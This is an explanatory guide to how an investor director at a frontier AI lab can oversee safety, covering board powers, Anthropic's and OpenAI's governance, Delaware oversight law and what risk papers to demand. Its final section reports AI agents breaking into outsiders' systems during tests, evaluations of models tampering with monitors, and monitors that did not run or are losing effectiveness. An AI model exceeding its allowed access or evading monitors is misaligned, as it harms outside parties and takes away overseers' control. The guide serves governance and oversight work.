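# How an investor director at an AI lab can oversee safety diligently

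## What is an investor director, and what powers come with the seat at an AI lab?

An investor director is a voting member of a company's board whom the company's investors chose, or who has close ties to one of them. Usually, a venture-capital firm leads a funding round and one of its partners joins the board as part of the deal. Many start-ups have such a director. The job is more unusual at a frontier lab, a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, because the director has some part in deciding how much risk to humanity the company runs. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the stock-market filing of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models.

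The size of that part depends on votes and contracts. As of December 2026, outside investors in Anthropic and in OpenAI cannot normally elect any director by their own votes. One investor still sits on Anthropic's board, but her position is weaker than it was a year ago, and most of this section is about why.

Three terms come up often in the papers that reach an AI lab's board. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or whether it tampers with a monitor when it has a reason to. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Internal deployment means using a model inside the lab, often before any public release, so a board that looks only at launches will miss that period.

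### What a board does, and what one director can do

Anthropic described the standard arrangement in 2023, when it announced how its own would differ. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their legal duties. Most directors outside management are part-time. They don't train models or run evaluations, and the people who do that work also write most of what the board reads.

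It is less clear whether the board or the chief executive decides on a dangerous release. Corporate law does not require the board to approve a model launch, so a board can reserve that decision for itself or leave it to the chief executive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to have the final say. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, though the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can intervene. A new director should therefore not assume that the hard cases will reach the board automatically.

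A director acting alone can question management, ask for documents, propose a resolution, vote against one, and have the minutes record the dissent and the reasons, but cannot make decisions for the board. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, gives every director access to the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the role. Boards often act between meetings by written consent, which in Delaware ordinarily requires every director's agreement, so one director can force a meeting on a proposed action by declining to sign.

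A director's access to information may matter more than their vote, because they can see much that outsiders can't. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, observes that outsiders struggle to judge how well these companies govern themselves because the law requires them to publish so little.

The board's binding decisions all require a majority vote, including hiring or dismissing the chief executive, creating a committee, rejecting a financing plan, and ordering management to bring certain releases to the board first. If all members of a seven-person board are present, a majority is four votes. An investor director who wants a model held back therefore needs the support of three colleagues, and much of the practical work of the seat is finding that support.

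Even a board majority can have less power in practice than the rules give it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was on the way back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is a poor test of safety oversight. It is better evidence of investors' power, since none of them had a vote on that board and their pressure still helped to undo its decision.

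### Influence with and without a vote

An investor can have a hand in a lab's decisions in several ways, and people often run them together.

An investor director votes, receives the board's papers, and owes legal duties to the company, not to the fund that employs them. A board observer attends and reads the papers but has no vote, and the board can usually ask an observer to leave when the talk turns to legal advice or to a conflict of interest. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI after Altman's return and gave it up in July 2024. Observers need not come from investors, either. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. (Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the body that now elects most of Anthropic's directors.)

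With a contractual veto, by contrast, the investor may never attend a meeting, but the company has promised not to take certain listed actions without the investor's consent. This is called a protective provision. In venture deals, the list typically includes selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's own. The veto can be very strong, but it covers only the listed actions, and a list drafted to protect money will not normally cover dangerous models.

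Some large investors have no vote on the board. At the frontier labs, these tend to be cloud or chip companies that also sell the lab its computing power. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, examined three such relationships in a January 2025 report: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. None of the three investors had a voting director, but their contracts gave them equity, certain rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs had also committed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' own cloud services. The staff thought the partnerships could also give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information, which an ordinary shareholder never gets.

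The stakes have since grown but still carry no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses Anthropic's final prospectus to put Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company's stock and Google's at 13.4%, all of it in a non-voting class. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of the same non-voting stock in a private sale alongside the IPO. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

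These companies have conditions on their money instead of votes. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. It paid half of that at the IPO, and the rest still depends on the milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts Anthropic filed that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. Broadcom, another chip company, has committed up to $42 billion in notes that take the place of rent on equipment, at 9% interest normally and 13% during what the agreement calls a breach period.

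Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, which seems right. But the terms can matter without any pressure from a supplier. If funding depends on chips running and revenue rising, holding a model back could cost the lab funding, and management can work out how much. A director who has not read the financing contracts won't know that cost, and so won't know what else is at stake when management argues against a delay.

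### Anthropic's investor seat, before and after the flotation

Anthropic is the best case to study because it deliberately created a board seat for investors, then went public in a way that changed the basis for that seat.

In an ordinary venture-backed company, founders and staff hold common stock and elect some of the directors, while investors hold preferred stock and elect others. Anthropic changed this pattern in 2023, when it closed its third major funding round, the Series C. It gave a special class of stock to the new Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and whose power to elect directors would grow in stages to a majority. It also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill, to give them a direct voice on the board. The venture firm Spark Capital had led the round, and its general partner Yasmin Razavi took a seat. The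 Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley* describes Razavi as the only outside investor on the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who worked through the company's charter, describes the board just before the flotation. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected Razavi. The Trust had the other four seats.

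For a time the investor director had more power than one vote in seven. Under earlier versions of the charter, matters listed in a private agreement had to be approved by either the investor director or at least 61% of the directors. On a full board of seven, 61% means five people, so the Trust's four directors would also have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Five of the other six directors could override the investor director's refusal, but the investor director's approval was the easiest way to meet the requirement. By loops's account, the provision was gone from the charter in force in October 2026. A narrower right remained: if the investor director withheld approval from certain new issues of stock, terms protecting investors against dilution would apply.

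Under the same charter, a vacancy on the board could give the investor director the deciding vote. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and in October his seat was still empty. That left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three whom it had not. The chief executive had an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the chief executive had not, he could have used that vote to defeat them in a three-three split. To win, they would have needed a fourth vote, most plausibly the investor director's. Nothing public suggests that such a vote took place.

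Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing from October, sets out the new voting terms. The Trust elects a majority of the board. On other stockholder votes, including the election of the remaining directors, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote. Members of the public buy Class A stock, which has one vote per share and the other 49.9% in total. Class N stock has the same economic rights but no vote unless the law requires one, and its holders are mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google.

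Four of the seven board seats belong to the Trust, though one is subject to a further approval, according to Zinner. The founders' candidates would win the other three by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share were voted against them. The founders also own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each by Lichtenberg's account, so the Class A vote could be unanimous against their candidates only if the founders voted against them too.

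The arrangement has a gap if the founders fall out, because outside shareholders would then have a great deal of influence. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

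An investor still appears to sit on the board. The day after the flotation closed, *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (Ciobanu, 2026), a profile for the Romanian news site HotNews, described Razavi as the only outside investor with a seat. That is a press profile and not a company record, so it deserves a little caution. The more important change is that investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the Trust fills four seats and a general vote fills the other three. Before November, Razavi could fall out with the founders and keep her seat as long as the preferred investors were content. Now the founders' share can determine whether she is re-elected. This matters if an investor director is expected to press unwelcome questions about safety, because the founders are the people who would have to answer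 them.

The seat also does not guarantee a place on the committee that does the detailed safety work. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from the week of the October filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust chose both. The same report notes that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules, which exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

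The Trust's powers are limited. It chooses directors but does not manage the company. Its original terms included what Anthropic called protective provisions, but these entitled the Trust to notice of certain major actions, not to a right to refuse them. From the start, large majorities of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

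The Trust's four directors can delay a model without the investor director's vote if all four are in place and agree. If they disagree or one of their seats is empty, her vote can decide the matter.

### OpenAI, and labs where a founder has control

OpenAI's investors have less than that. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. (Anthropic has the same legal form.) A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's corporation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director. The restructuring left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, slightly larger than the Foundation's,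 but no power to elect directors.

An investor can therefore join and stay on OpenAI's board only if the Foundation wants them there. But the Foundation may not act as a check on commercial pressure, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Aprill worries that people in that position will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping some Foundation directors off the company's board, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

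Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company, which also trains large AI models. His shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for publicly traded shares, and have long given him a majority of the votes. Outside shareholders can't outvote him in board elections, so an investor on the board serves with his agreement. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders have similar control over three of the company's seven board seats, but the other four belong to a body they do not formally control.

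| Lab | Who elects the directors | Investor seats | Investor vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, just before the flotation | The Trust, four; common shareholders, two; preferred investors, one | One reserved seat (Razavi) | Earlier charters: listed matters needed the investor director or 61% of the board. By October 2026: anti-dilution terms on some stock issues |
| Anthropic, since November 2026 | The Trust, four; a general vote in which the founders' share has 50.1%, three | None reserved; Razavi reportedly still sits | No vote for Amazon, Google and other partners on general matters; conditions in financing contracts |
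| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, all | None reserved | Some consultation, control and exclusivity rights for cloud partners, as of the January 2025 report |
| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | None reserved | None known |

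## What standard of diligence should the director be held to?

An investor director owes the company the same legal duties, called fiduciary duties, as every other director. The duty of care means making decisions attentively and on good information. The duty of loyalty means acting for the company and not for oneself or one's fund. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Delaware judges decide what these duties require of a board that must watch for danger, and they require rather little. But the cases name specific things a board must have, and a director can ask for those without first winning an argument about how dangerous AI is.

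### The legal minimum

The duty of oversight began with *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a ruling on whether to approve a settlement between a health-care company's directors and its shareholders. Allen, who then headed Delaware's business court, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information, including on whether it is obeying the law. They may not wait until something makes them suspicious. Allen let directors decide how detailed the system should be.

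Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach and held that a board can breach the duty either by failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The second kind of breach typically involves ignoring a "red flag", a warning so plain that no director could honestly overlook it. So directors can't protect themselves by staying uninformed or by doing nothing about the problems they learn of.

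*Stone* also made oversight a matter of loyalty. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Bad oversight can therefore cost directors their own money even where the charter protects them from other claims. But a shareholder has to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. The title of Cleary Gottlieb's client note, *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006), is a fair summary.

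Procedural rules make these cases even rarer. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first show that the board can't fairly decide whether to bring the case, usually because most of its members face a real prospect of liability. They have to show this with whatever minutes and board papers they can get from the company beforehand, and most claims have failed at this stage. According to Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, perhaps the first trial of such a claim against a public company's director took place in July 2025, almost thirty years after Allen's ruling. The company was Meta, and the parties settled on the second day.

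### What the courts found missing

Two cases got past that hurdle and made the duty concrete. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, revived a suit over food safety against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. In 2021 another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let a similar suit over aircraft safety go ahead against Boeing's directors. Both judges ruled before trial and took the shareholders' allegations as true, though many came from the boards' own minutes.

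The gaps they described can serve as a checklist for an AI lab. A director should be able to point to a document for each item.

1. A board committee whose written remit names catastrophic risk. Blue Bell had no committee for food safety, and Boeing had none for the safety of its aircraft.
2. Fixed dates on which the board discusses safety. Strine gave quarterly or twice-yearly sessions as examples.
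3. A written rule on what management must report, and how soon. The drugmaker Teligent's board allegedly had no such rule. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court held that a system in which management decides whether and when to report does not meet the minimum.
4. Bad results as well as good ones. In 2014 Blue Bell's managers told the board that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They did not mention that ten tests that year had found listeria. A lab's board would be in the same position if it heard that a model had passed its safety tests, but not that staff disputed how the tests were run.
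5. A way for warnings from lower down the company to reach directors. At both companies managers had seen warning signs that never got to the board.
6. Minutes that record what directors asked and what management answered. Where Blue Bell's minutes were silent, the court was willing to infer that no discussion had taken place.
7. A record of what the board did about each serious warning, and by when.

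The last item comes from cases about ignored warnings. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) describes a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank. After learning that the bank was breaking the law, its directors allegedly took a year and a half to stop because they wanted time to replace the revenue. The court thought this could amount to bad faith, even though the directors had not ignored the news. A lab's directors could face the same choice if a deployed model is found to breach a legal requirement and customers depend on it.

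Blue Bell's directors argued in their defence that regulators inspected the plants, staff had safety manuals, and the company paid for outside audits. A lab's directors might argue something similar. Strine replied that this showed management following routine rules but did not show the board monitoring anything. By the same reasoning, a published safety framework and a visit from outside testers would not count as board oversight unless the results reached the directors. A committee that exists mainly on paper is not enough either. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* cites a 2020 case, *Hughes v. Hu*, in which the court refused to let the mere trappings of oversight protect an audit committee that had failed to follow up on years of warnings.

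None of these items costs much. They take some days of directors' time each year and some staff work.

### What happened when Boeing adopted the checklist

Boeing is the best available test of whether the checklist makes a company safer, because the company adopted nearly all of it. To settle the 2021 case, Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors, set reporting requirements, promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the roles of chair and chief executive. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every board meeting. One class of report was meant to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable.

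In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August, finding that the board had been attentive and that the shareholders were trying to use the volume of its reports against it.

The opinion's treatment of stamping errors at Boeing should trouble anyone who relies on the checklist. Workers had to stamp records to certify that they had completed a step or an inspection, and some stamped them wrongly. Management repeatedly reported this to directors, and in 2023 it told them that the rate of non-compliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn considered this an ongoing risk that management was working on, not a red flag that required the board to act.

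One company's experience can't settle the matter. Boeing might have done worse without the committee, and Zurn found that many of the reported problems had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Still, Boeing's board had most of the items on the list, read for two years that a safety problem was not improving, and stayed within the law. The checklist makes sure directors hear about problems but leaves them largely free to decide how to respond.

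The 2026 ruling also allows a good deal of commercial pressure. The shareholders argued that Boeing's production targets were too aggressive to meet safely. Zurn treated monthly targets as business decisions, which judges presume directors make in good faith, and noted that Boeing had sometimes pushed its dates back. A court would probably see a lab's release schedule the same way unless the directors knew that meeting it meant breaking the law. Yim and colleagues think the decision suggests a narrower view of liability than other recent cases, including Regions Bank, though they accept that the facts differ.

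### Does the duty cover an AI catastrophe?

No court has yet decided. The strongest reason for doubt is that Delaware judges distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but how much risk it should take within the law is a business question, which judges are reluctant to revisit in hindsight. They refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for huge losses on subprime mortgages, and they dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into thousands of customers' networks. Deciding that a model is safe enough to release looks much like a business judgement, especially when experts disagree.

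Misuse by outsiders fits the duty even less well. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, reports a ruling that the duty of oversight concerns a company's own compliance and does not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties. A terrorist who used a lab's model to design a pathogen would be a third party.

Zurn's test also poses a problem for AI, because a warning counts only if the misconduct it implies is similar to what later caused the harm. This requirement is manageable for aircraft, which tend to fail in familiar ways. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the warnings before one may only loosely resemble it.

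On the other side, Strine put most weight on whether a risk was "mission critical", and food safety was critical to a company that sold only ice cream. A lab that sells only AI models is in much the same position. It would also struggle to plead ignorance if, like Anthropic, it has warned investors of existential risks. In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware court could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable for bad faith even over a pure business risk. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that some AI risks are extreme enough to qualify. That is possible, but a director would be unwise to count on a court agreeing.

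Legislation gives a firmer basis because it turns some safety questions into legal ones. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes reporting duties and requires the larger developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. If a board learns that management skipped a test the lab's framework requires before release, it may now be learning of illegal conduct, whereas a few years ago this would have been a business matter.

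Stanford Law School's analysis concludes that the company's chief lawyer should present such risks to the board as matters of compliance and safety, not as business risk. An investor director can ask for this at the next meeting by requesting a list of which safety commitments are legally binding, which models they apply to, and who checks each one. The list should specify the models because a capable one trained with less computing power could fall below the computing threshold. Once the board has the list, it is much harder to present a breach as just another moderate warning in a long report.

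But the new laws leave much of the standard to the companies. SB 53 requires a framework but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so a lab can lower its chance of a breach by promising less. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A director who pushes for precise ones adds to the board's legal exposure and should say so openly, because colleagues will hear it from counsel anyway.

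Under current law, a board very likely breaches its duty of oversight if it has no system for learning about catastrophic risk, at least where statutes govern that risk. Directors probably also breach it if they knowingly let the lab break SB 53 or the EU Act. But a board that reads the evidence, breaks no rule, and wrongly decides that a dangerous model is safe enough probably does not breach the duty, even though this may be the most likely way for a well-run lab to cause a disaster.

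### Why the moral standard is higher

Allen argued for treating directors leniently because a harsher rule would put capable people off serving on boards, and because shareholders who want better judgement from directors should elect different ones.

Neither does much for the people an AI accident would hurt, who didn't elect the board and most of whom have no shares to sell. Anthropic's new shareholders could at least read its warning about existential risk before they bought, but nobody else was offered a choice. Outsiders also can't enforce the duty of oversight, because directors owe it to the company. Three people died in the outbreak behind the Blue Bell case, but the suit was about the money shareholders lost, which Strine called a less consequential harm. The argument about putting people off serving as directors is a good one against large damages awards, but it is much weaker against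 a moral standard, which doesn't put anyone's personal assets at risk.

For a director at an AI lab, then, diligence should mean effort in proportion to the possible harm and to the director's power to prevent it. A formula from the law of accidents helps to show what this involves. Learned Hand, an American federal judge, proposed in 1947 that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would avoid. Adapted to a director, it looks like this:

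B < Δp × L

The director should take a precaution if its burden B, including any delay, is smaller than Δp × L, where L is the size of the loss and Δp is how much the director's effort lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent repeat of a pathogen test takes two weeks and lowers the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by one in 50,000. The repeat saves twenty lives on average, which looks well worth a two-week delay.

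Real cases are much harder, because nobody can measure Δp. A rival may release a similar model anyway, so a delay may prevent less harm than it seems to. The model may also do some good during those two weeks. The formula still separates the questions directors should debate, though it won't give the board an answer.

How much diligence a director owes also depends on the director's power. A director with one vote in seven can do little alone to stop a release, but can read the full test results, press management on them, and talk to colleagues before the meeting. These steps take so little effort that even a small Δp justifies them. When one vote could decide the outcome, Δp is larger and the director owes more effort. The investor's seat on Anthropic's six-member board in October 2026 therefore called for more preparation than the same seat would on a full board where the Trust's four directors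 agreed.

A part-time director with no technical training can fairly be held to this standard, because nobody has to accept a seat at a frontier lab. Hand might have thought it asks too much. Allen quotes him, from an earlier case, excusing a passive director because directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". That is a reasonable defence against a lawsuit. But a director who can't judge the evidence can ask the board to pay for someone who can, and one who has no time for the work is taking a seat that somebody else could use.

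Seven directors could each decide that their own effort makes no difference. Each would be nearly right, but the board as a whole would do nothing. A director should therefore also estimate how much harm a majority could prevent, and base their effort on that larger figure.

### When the director's fund profits from speed

So far this assumes a director who wants to get the answer right, but an investor director also has a reason to favor an early release. A partner in a fund has duties to the people whose money it manages, and probably a share of its profits. The fund gains if the lab releases early and does well, but if the release causes a disaster, the fund can lose only what its stake was worth, and outsiders bear the rest of the losses.

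*In re Trados* (2013) is the leading Delaware case on investor directors with divided loyalties. The board of Trados, a software company, sold it for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million through a bonus plan, investors holding preferred stock received the rest, and ordinary shareholders got nothing. Several directors were partners in venture funds that received part of the proceeds. The court held that these directors had a conflict because they owed duties to both their fund and the company. Because most of the board had a conflict of some kind, the directors had to prove that the deal was fair. They had handled the sale badly and given little thought to the ordinary shareholders, but they won because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

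Under *Trados*, a director may not run a company for the benefit of the fund that appointed them and must instead be loyal to the company and its ordinary shareholders. But on safety, the company and those shareholders may have the same interests as the fund, because all of them profit from speed. A director could therefore comply fully with *Trados* and still neglect everyone outside the company.

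Public benefit law partly addresses this, because it obliges directors at Anthropic and OpenAI to balance outsiders' interests against profit. A director there who votes to give up revenue for safety is on solid legal ground, but it is much less clear that the law would ever force such a vote. A balancing decision is safe from challenge if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Under the statute, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue, so the public cannot. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which for Anthropic is about 24,000 shares at the flotation price.

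Recusal, where the director leaves the room and does not vote, works well for a narrow conflict. If the fund is buying more of the lab's stock, or has invested in a company that wants a contract with the lab, the investor director should step out. Delaware law encourages this by giving some legal protection to deals that disinterested directors approve. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* notes a June 2026 ruling that gives directors a "heightened" presumption of disinterestedness if the board has judged them independent under stock-exchange rules. A director may therefore be legally disinterested and still have a large financial stake in the outcome.

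Nearly every release affects the value of the fund's stake, so an investor director who stepped out whenever it did would have almost nothing to do. Recusal would also leave the decision to executives who may own far more stock. And it can make it harder for the board to delay a release. If management can release a model unless the board objects, a motion to delay needs four votes whether six or all seven directors are present, so recusal removes a possible vote for delay without reducing the number needed. It would usually be better for the director to disclose the fund's stake, stay, and expect colleagues to discount the director's arguments for speed. The director's arguments for delay deserve extra weight because they run against the fund's interest.

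OpenAI has gone furthest, by changing what directors may consider. Delaware's attorney general made several commitments a condition of not objecting to the company's 2025 restructuring. Under those commitments, directors of the operating company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). An investor on that board could not properly argue that a safety delay would cost too much.

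The rule's weak point is that a director who wants a quick release can defend it under OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The director can say that people need the benefits soon, or that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Sometimes that will be true, and nobody can see whether it is the director's real motive. Someone also has to decide whether a question is about safety at all. There is no public example of the rule changing a decision.

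Before a major release, a director at any lab could ask for the safety case in a separate paper with no revenue figures, and write down whether the model seems safe enough before opening the commercial paper. If the director's view changes after seeing the revenue figures, the director will at least know that the figures were the reason.

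## What risk information should the director demand, and how often?

The Delaware cases call for a written rule on what management must report to the board and how soon. At a frontier lab, that rule should cover the current risk report, evaluation results and their limits, the models in internal deployment, safeguards that testers have tried to break, near misses, departures from the safety framework, forecasts of when models will cross the next capability threshold, and the views of staff who disagree. Labs already write much of this down for their own use or for regulators, so a director mostly has to make sure it reaches the board in full and in time.

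OpenAI's directors had good reason to want such a rule in 2026. In July, AI agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

### The eight standing papers

The risk report is the lab's written case about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are enough. Directors should receive the full report, including anything the lab redacts before publication. It should open with management's conclusion, the assumptions that conclusion most depends on, and the findings that would change it. Management should also mark every change since the previous edition, because a director comparing two long documents could easily miss that "very low" risk has become "low".

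A director needs enough detail about evaluation results to judge how much weight to give them. For each test, the board needs to know how many trials and distinct scenarios it included, who ran it, which version of the model they tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model seemed to realise it was being tested. The board paper should also list tests that the lab planned but did not finish, since a lab on a tight schedule can drop an awkward test without anyone deciding to hide it.

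The board needs a list of models in internal deployment because a lab may never release its most dangerous model. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI identified an internal-only research model as the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. The list should show what each model can do, roughly how many copies run at once, which systems they can reach, and which monitors cover them. It should include models still in training or under test.

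The board should see how often testers beat each safeguard and how much of the lab's model use that safeguard covers, because a safeguard can fail when someone gets past it or when nobody has switched it on. OpenAI has acknowledged that in one incident the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog project run by advocacy groups, points out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that protect released models. The figures need regular updating because monitoring can become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. It finds that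 many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. The number of near misses means little unless the board also knows how thoroughly the lab searched for them. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems during tests. The scan had missed a batch of transcripts. The company found a fourth case, from January, in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A director who read the July figure could usefully have asked which transcripts the company had not searched.

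Departures from safety frameworks are hard to list because the frameworks are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so it is hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Labs have revised their frameworks since, but a director should still ask for a log of every skipped test, missed deadline and exception, and of every time management had to interpret a commitment.

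The log should include changes to the framework itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older framework applies to internal deployment, while the newer one mostly covers models that outsiders can use. An OpenAI director should ask about both, since a breach of the older one may carry no legal penalty and management could be tempted not to report it.

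The log should also record breaks with past practice. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The decision may not have broken any written promise, and Anthropic may have had a good reason for it, but directors should hear about such decisions from management before they read about them in the press.

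Forecasts give a board time to get safeguards ready. For each threshold in the framework, management should estimate a range of dates for when models will cross it, list what the lab must have in place by the earliest date, and show how its previous forecasts turned out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, its highest level, because the company planned to update the document before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities by September 2026 and still had not updated the document. With a forecast a few months earlier, directors could have learned that the lab would soon need rules it had not written.

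The people who ran the tests should also be able to tell the board in their own words where they disagree. A manager's summary can easily turn "this test is invalid" into "the team discussed methodology". If nobody dissents, the paper should name the people management asked.

| Paper | Every quarter | Before a major decision | At once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Full report, with changes marked | What the decision would change | New evidence undermines the main conclusion |
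| Evaluation results | Trends across models | Full results for this model, with limits | A model crosses a danger threshold |
| Internal deployment | Full list | This model's access and monitors | A model gains access that nobody approved |
| Safeguards | Failures and coverage | Attempts to break this model's safeguards | A safeguard is broken or switched off |
| Near misses | All of them, and how staff searched | Any involving this model or a close relative | Any event on the trigger list |
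| Framework departures | Full log | Any exception the decision needs | Breach of a legally binding commitment |
| Threshold forecasts | New dates and past accuracy | Whether this step could cross a threshold | A threshold now looks likely before the next meeting |
| Staff dissent | Unresolved disagreements | Statements in the authors' own words | An executive overrules a warning to protect the schedule |

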